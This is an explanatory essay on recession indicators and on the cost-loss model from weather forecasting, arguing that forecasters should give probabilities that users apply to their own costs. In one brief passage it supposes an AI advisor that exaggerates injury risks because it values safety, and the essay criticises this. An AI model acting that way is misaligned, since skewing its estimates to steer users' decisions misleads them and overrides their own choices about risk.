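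Two years later, the Sahm rule gave what seems to have been a false alarm. The indicator reached 0.53 in July 2024, and *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported Sahm's own warning that "this time really could be different". More than a year later, the NBER had still not dated a recession to that period. The rule had an excellent record until then, and *‘I just don’t have a good feeling about this’* (Pringle, 2026) quotes J.P. Morgan's view that it was completely accurate from 1959 until the pandemic.

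In Pringle's article, Sahm advises policymakers not to rely too heavily on the rule. Hiring was very low in January 2026, which was bad for people looking for work, but the indicator was only 0.35 because there were few layoffs. Sahm worries that officials will hear "no recession" and conclude that the labour market is fine.

### What waiting gained and what it cost

The committee probably avoided a mistaken recession announcement more by looking at several indicators than by waiting. It would probably not have announced a recession even if BEA's first figures had been exactly right, because the falls in GDP were shallow and employment was growing strongly. Waiting also removed the risk of announcing a recession based on a figure that later changed sign. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called the two-quarter fall "a statistical illusion" after the revision.

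The delay does the committee very little harm, since it sets no interest rates and pays no benefits, but other people had to act in the meantime. On 27 July 2022, the day before BEA published its second-quarter figure, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.75 percentage points to bring down inflation. Fortune (2022) reported that the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, did not think the country was in a recession, because there were "too many areas of the economy, performing too well". According to Axios' *Powell* (2022), he cited the 2.7 million jobs added so far that year.

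Powell gave a verdict and the main evidence for it, so listeners could disagree with his reasoning. He also risked being wrong in public, which the committee avoids by waiting. If officials had relied on the committee in the recession that began in December 2007, they would have waited a year before starting to help people who had lost their jobs.

Employ America, a policy research group, makes a related criticism of the quick rules. Economists usually design them to avoid false alarms, so the risk of a recession can be substantial before any rule is triggered. The rules can help a government respond to a recession but are less useful for preventing one. A central bank that wants to prevent a recession needs to know how likely one is and how much it would lose by acting unnecessarily.

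### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have worked out how to divide this job between those who make forecasts and those who use them. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains the cost-loss model, which the forecasting researcher Allan Murphy analysed in the 1960s.

Suppose bad weather has probability *p* and would cause an unprotected person a loss *L*. Protection costs *C* and prevents the whole loss. Without it, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, so protection is worth buying when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

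Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of frost tonight. Two fruit growers would each lose £10,000 of blossom in a frost, but one can heat their orchard more cheaply than the other.

| | Apple grower | Pear grower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of heating the orchard | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Loss from frost without heating | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Probability above which heating is worthwhile | 20% | 40% |
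| Expected loss without heating at 30% | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Better choice | Heat | Don't heat |

Advising everyone to heat their orchards would leave the pear grower £1,000 worse off on average, while advising everyone not to would leave the apple grower £1,000 worse off. A forecaster can serve both by giving a probability, which each grower can compare with their own costs.

The ratio *C*/*L* is another switching value. Here each user sets their own threshold, whereas a fact-checking model that abstains at low confidence applies one threshold for all its readers. The probability doesn't have to be exact either, because both growers would make the same choices at any probability between 20% and 40%.

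A "frost" or "no frost" forecast has a threshold built into it, so it suits only some users. Palmer and Richardson show this with forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. They compared a single detailed forecast with an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts. The share of the set that predicts such rain gives its probability. They scored each approach on a scale from 0 (knowing only how often such rain usually falls) to 1 (perfect foresight).

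The ensemble was more valuable than the single forecast at every cost-loss ratio. The single forecast had no value for users with very low or very high ratios, who would have done better to rely on the usual frequency of rain. Both authors have worked on ensemble forecasting and were writing in the newsletter of the European forecasting centre that runs the ensemble, but they admit that forecasters can improve the single forecast by attaching probabilities based on its past errors, which supports the same conclusion.

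The ensemble's value, averaged over all cost-loss ratios between 0 and 1, equals the Brier skill score, a standard measure that compares a forecast's Brier score with that of a simple reference forecast. A forecaster can therefore improve forecasts for users in general without knowing what any of them could lose.

### Users who fear a very bad month

Two people with the same costs and losses may want different thresholds, because some users care more about avoiding ruin than about minimising the average loss, which is what the basic model does. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculates how much difference this makes.

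In Stephenson's example, it freezes on one day in 30 on average, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A warning system can catch more freezing days only by giving more false alarms. The average loss is lowest when the system gives a false alarm on about 8% of the days without a freeze, but the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest when that rate is about 23%.

If a freeze costs £10,000 and protection costs £1,000, Stephenson's formulas give the following results for a 30-day month.

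| Policy | Freezing days caught | Average monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never protect | 0% | £10,000 |
| False alarms on 8% of other days | about 47% | about £8,100 |
| False alarms on 23% of other days | about 75% | about £9,900 |

The most cautious of these policies saves almost nothing on average, but a grower who would go bankrupt after two unprotected freezes may sensibly choose it. A grower with plenty of savings should prefer the cheaper policy. An advisor that told both growers to act on the same warnings would be deciding for them how much risk to take.

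### Probabilities that people can use

Forecasters sometimes exaggerate a probability to make people take precautions. The Weather Channel has admitted doing this with small chances of rain, so that a true chance of 5% might appear as 20%. Suppose a user could pay £1,000 to avoid a £10,000 loss. They should ignore a 5% risk, but would pay for protection if they saw 20%, leaving them £500 worse off on average. An AI advisor that overstated the chance of injuries because it thought safety was important would be making the same mistake, hiding a value judgement inside a factual estimate where the user couldn't correct it.

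Even when forecasters give honest probabilities, many precautions will look wasted. If the apple grower heats the orchard on 100 nights with a 30% chance of frost, frost will come on only about 30 of them. A forecaster who had told the grower to "heat tonight" each time would seem to have been wrong about 70 times, even though the 30% forecasts were accurate. A grower who was given the probability would at least know to expect this.

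*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares conventional, physics-based forecasts with data-driven AI forecasts from the same European centre. Its calculations account for the loss of trust after repeated false alarms. The value of a forecast depended heavily on assumptions about how losses compound, so comparing AI and conventional forecasts fairly requires more than an accuracy score.

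Forecasters may also worry that people will trust a number less if it comes with a statement of uncertainty. The Nuffield Foundation's *Communicating uncertainty in data without undermining trust* describes a research project on this risk, and the experiments by Kerr and colleagues are fairly reassuring about it.

The cost-loss model assumes that users understand the probability, but they may not. Most of Brick and Freeman's participants misread "Effectiveness: 67%", and people could similarly misread "a 30% chance of recession". It could mean a 30% chance that GDP will fall for two quarters, or that the NBER will eventually date a peak to this year. In 2022, BEA's first estimates met the two-quarter definition, but the NBER never dated a peak to that year. A forecaster should therefore name the event and the period along with the number.

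### Conflicting forecasts and vague ones

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of frost and another gives 50%. At the average of 30%, the apple grower should heat and the pear grower should not. But neither should heat if the lower forecast is right, and both should if the higher one is right. Reporting only the average would hide that each grower's best choice depends on which forecaster is right.

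An advisor could instead report "10% to 50%". This is more honest, but the range could mean either that one forecaster is very unsure or that two forecasters disagree. The growers would want to know which, because the two cases have different remedies, as do conflicting and insufficient evidence.

Some users don't need the disagreement resolved. Whichever forecaster is right, a grower with a threshold of 5% should heat and one with a threshold of 60% should not. Pan and colleagues' interval test uses the same reasoning, but with a range of weights instead of probabilities. An advisor can tell these users which choice follows from their own costs and give the others both forecasts.

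In August 2022, an AI advisor could have reported that GDP had shrunk at a rate of 0.6%, that income-based output had grown at 1.4%, and that BEA would revise both figures. A business owner would have learned more from that than from the average of +0.4% or from a statement that the outlook was "uncertain".

### A check that trade-offs don't have

Because frost either comes or doesn't, one night can't show whether a 30% forecast was right. But if frost comes on 60 of 100 nights with a 30% forecast, the forecaster's probabilities have been too low. Users can compare forecasters' records and stop listening to bad forecasters.

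Recession forecasts are harder to check because recessions are rare, the BEA revises the data for years, and an NBER committee ultimately judges whether a recession occurred. But the committee does eventually publish dates, and it did not identify a recession in 2022, so a forecaster who predicted one for that year can't claim that the NBER agreed.

Later events can show whether a forecast was right, but not whether a trade-off was. If an advisor predicts that the fictional city's charge will cut injuries by 10%, the city can count the injuries. But no later count can show whether the advisor was right to decide that fewer injuries matter more than lower shop takings. If the council changed its mind after seeing the results, that would show only that councillors' priorities had changed, or that they hadn't understood what the charge would do.

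The cost-loss model contains both kinds of judgement. For the growers, *C* and *L* are sums of money they can look up. But Palmer and Richardson also apply the model to a governor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane, where *L* includes human suffering, and they assume that someone can put a number on that suffering. Forecasters' records can show whether their hurricane probabilities are accurate, but not whether that number is right.
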